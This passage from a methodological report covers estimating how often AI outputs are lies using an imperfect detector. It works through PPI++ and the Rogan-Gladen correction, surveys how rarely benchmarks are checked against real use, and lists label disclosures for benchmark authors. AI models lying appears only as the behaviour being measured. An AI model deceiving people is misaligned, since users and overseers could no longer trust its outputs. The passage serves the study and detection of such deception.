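Here p(all) is the share of all outputs that the detector flags, p(sample) is the share of the labelled sample that it flags, and y(sample) is the share of the sample that really are lies. Adding the term in brackets corrects p(all) for the detector's bias on the sample. Suppose the developer labels 2,000 random outputs and finds two lies, and the detector flags 202 of the 2,000. The estimate is 0.1008 + (0.001 − 0.101) = 0.0008, close to the true rate of 0.001.

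That closeness is lucky. With a detector that raises so many false alarms, the number of flags in the sample varies a good deal by chance, and the margin of error is about nine times as wide as it would be if the developer ignored the detector and used the 2,000 labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the detector a weight λ:

prevalence = y(sample) + λ[p(all) − p(sample)]

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the labels. PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the running detector in ordinary use, the best λ is about 0.009, so the detector's flags would get almost no weight and would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. If half the outputs were lies, the same detector could reduce the variance by as much as 64%. The method is therefore much more useful for common behaviours than for rare ones.

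The usual form of the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population. *Revisiting inference after prediction* states this assumption explicitly and notes that Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the method to cases where it doesn't hold. Constructed items violate the assumption. If the developer used the 200 invented transcripts as the labelled sample, half of them would be lies and the detector would have flagged 100 of the 200. The estimated bias would therefore be zero, and the formula would return 10.08%, the uncorrected flag rate. The trusted labels must also be correct, and correct labels are often hardest to get for real outputs.

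The two methods differ in how far a developer can reuse the labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the Rogan-Gladen correction needs only the detector's error rates, which can be reused for several models if they stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on each model's own outputs. A company that releases models often would spend less on labeling with the first method, but the error rates could change unnoticed with each new model.

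### How often researchers make these checks

The survey of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues suggests that comparisons with real use are rare. They report that 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but this figure seems to include benchmarks that reviewers already considered realistic. In the detailed counts, reviewers recorded an actual comparison of results for only 23 benchmarks, with 119 recorded as realistic in themselves and 308 as having no comparison. Of the benchmarks surveyed, 28.5% consisted entirely of constructed tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

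Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 94% acknowledged some uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Only 34% specified which risks they did not cover, and 89% used a fixed set of test data. For 79%, the main or only result was a yes-or-no rate, such as the share of harmful responses. One author classified the benchmarks and a second reviewed the classifications, so the second was not working blind. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

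Neither review counted how many benchmarks had a second person check the labels. Yu and colleagues say that efforts to reduce uncertainty mostly address the reliability of evaluators or human annotations, through voting and measures of agreement, but they give no figure. The share of benchmarks with unchecked author-fixed labels is therefore unknown.

Both reviews include checklists for benchmark authors. Yu and colleagues' list covers agreement between raters, possible annotation bias, the source of the test prompts and how any synthetic prompts were validated. They applied it to AIR 2024, a benchmark of how often models refuse harmful requests, which fully met 7 of the 37 items. AIR 2024 met the item on agreement because its makers had compared their model judge with human labels and got a kappa of 0.86. But that figure applies to the judge's scoring of responses, and a benchmark can meet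 this item even if nobody outside the project has checked what its prompts are supposed to test. Neither checklist covers whether the person who wrote a test item also set its label.

### What to disclose without a second annotator

An author who cannot pay for an audit can still give readers most of what they need to judge the scores. Much of this information costs nothing, because the author already has it:

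- Who set the labels, whether the same person wrote the items, and whether any labels changed after the author had seen a detector's results. The author should also state plainly that nobody else checked them.
- Whether the label describes the author's instruction, the model's output or its belief. If it describes belief, the author should publish the evidence for each item.
- The full recipe, including prompts, templates, any model that wrote the text, and the rules for discarding items. The number of discarded items matters too, since a filter may have removed the cases that detectors find hardest.
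- Any overlap with the detector's training data, such as shared prompts, templates or authors. Overlap makes it more likely that the detector repeats the author's mistakes.
- The four counts behind precision and recall, the threshold, and how the author chose it. With these, readers can calculate the scores for any error rate or prevalence they find plausible.
- The range of scores under stated rates of label error. For the running detector, error rates of up to 10% under each label would put both precision and recall anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00.
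- The share of positive items, with a warning that precision applies only at that share.
- The kinds of case the author left out, especially contested ones.

The author should also release the transcripts without labels and put the labels in a separate file. Anyone with two colleagues and a few days could then carry out the audit that the author lacked the resources to do.
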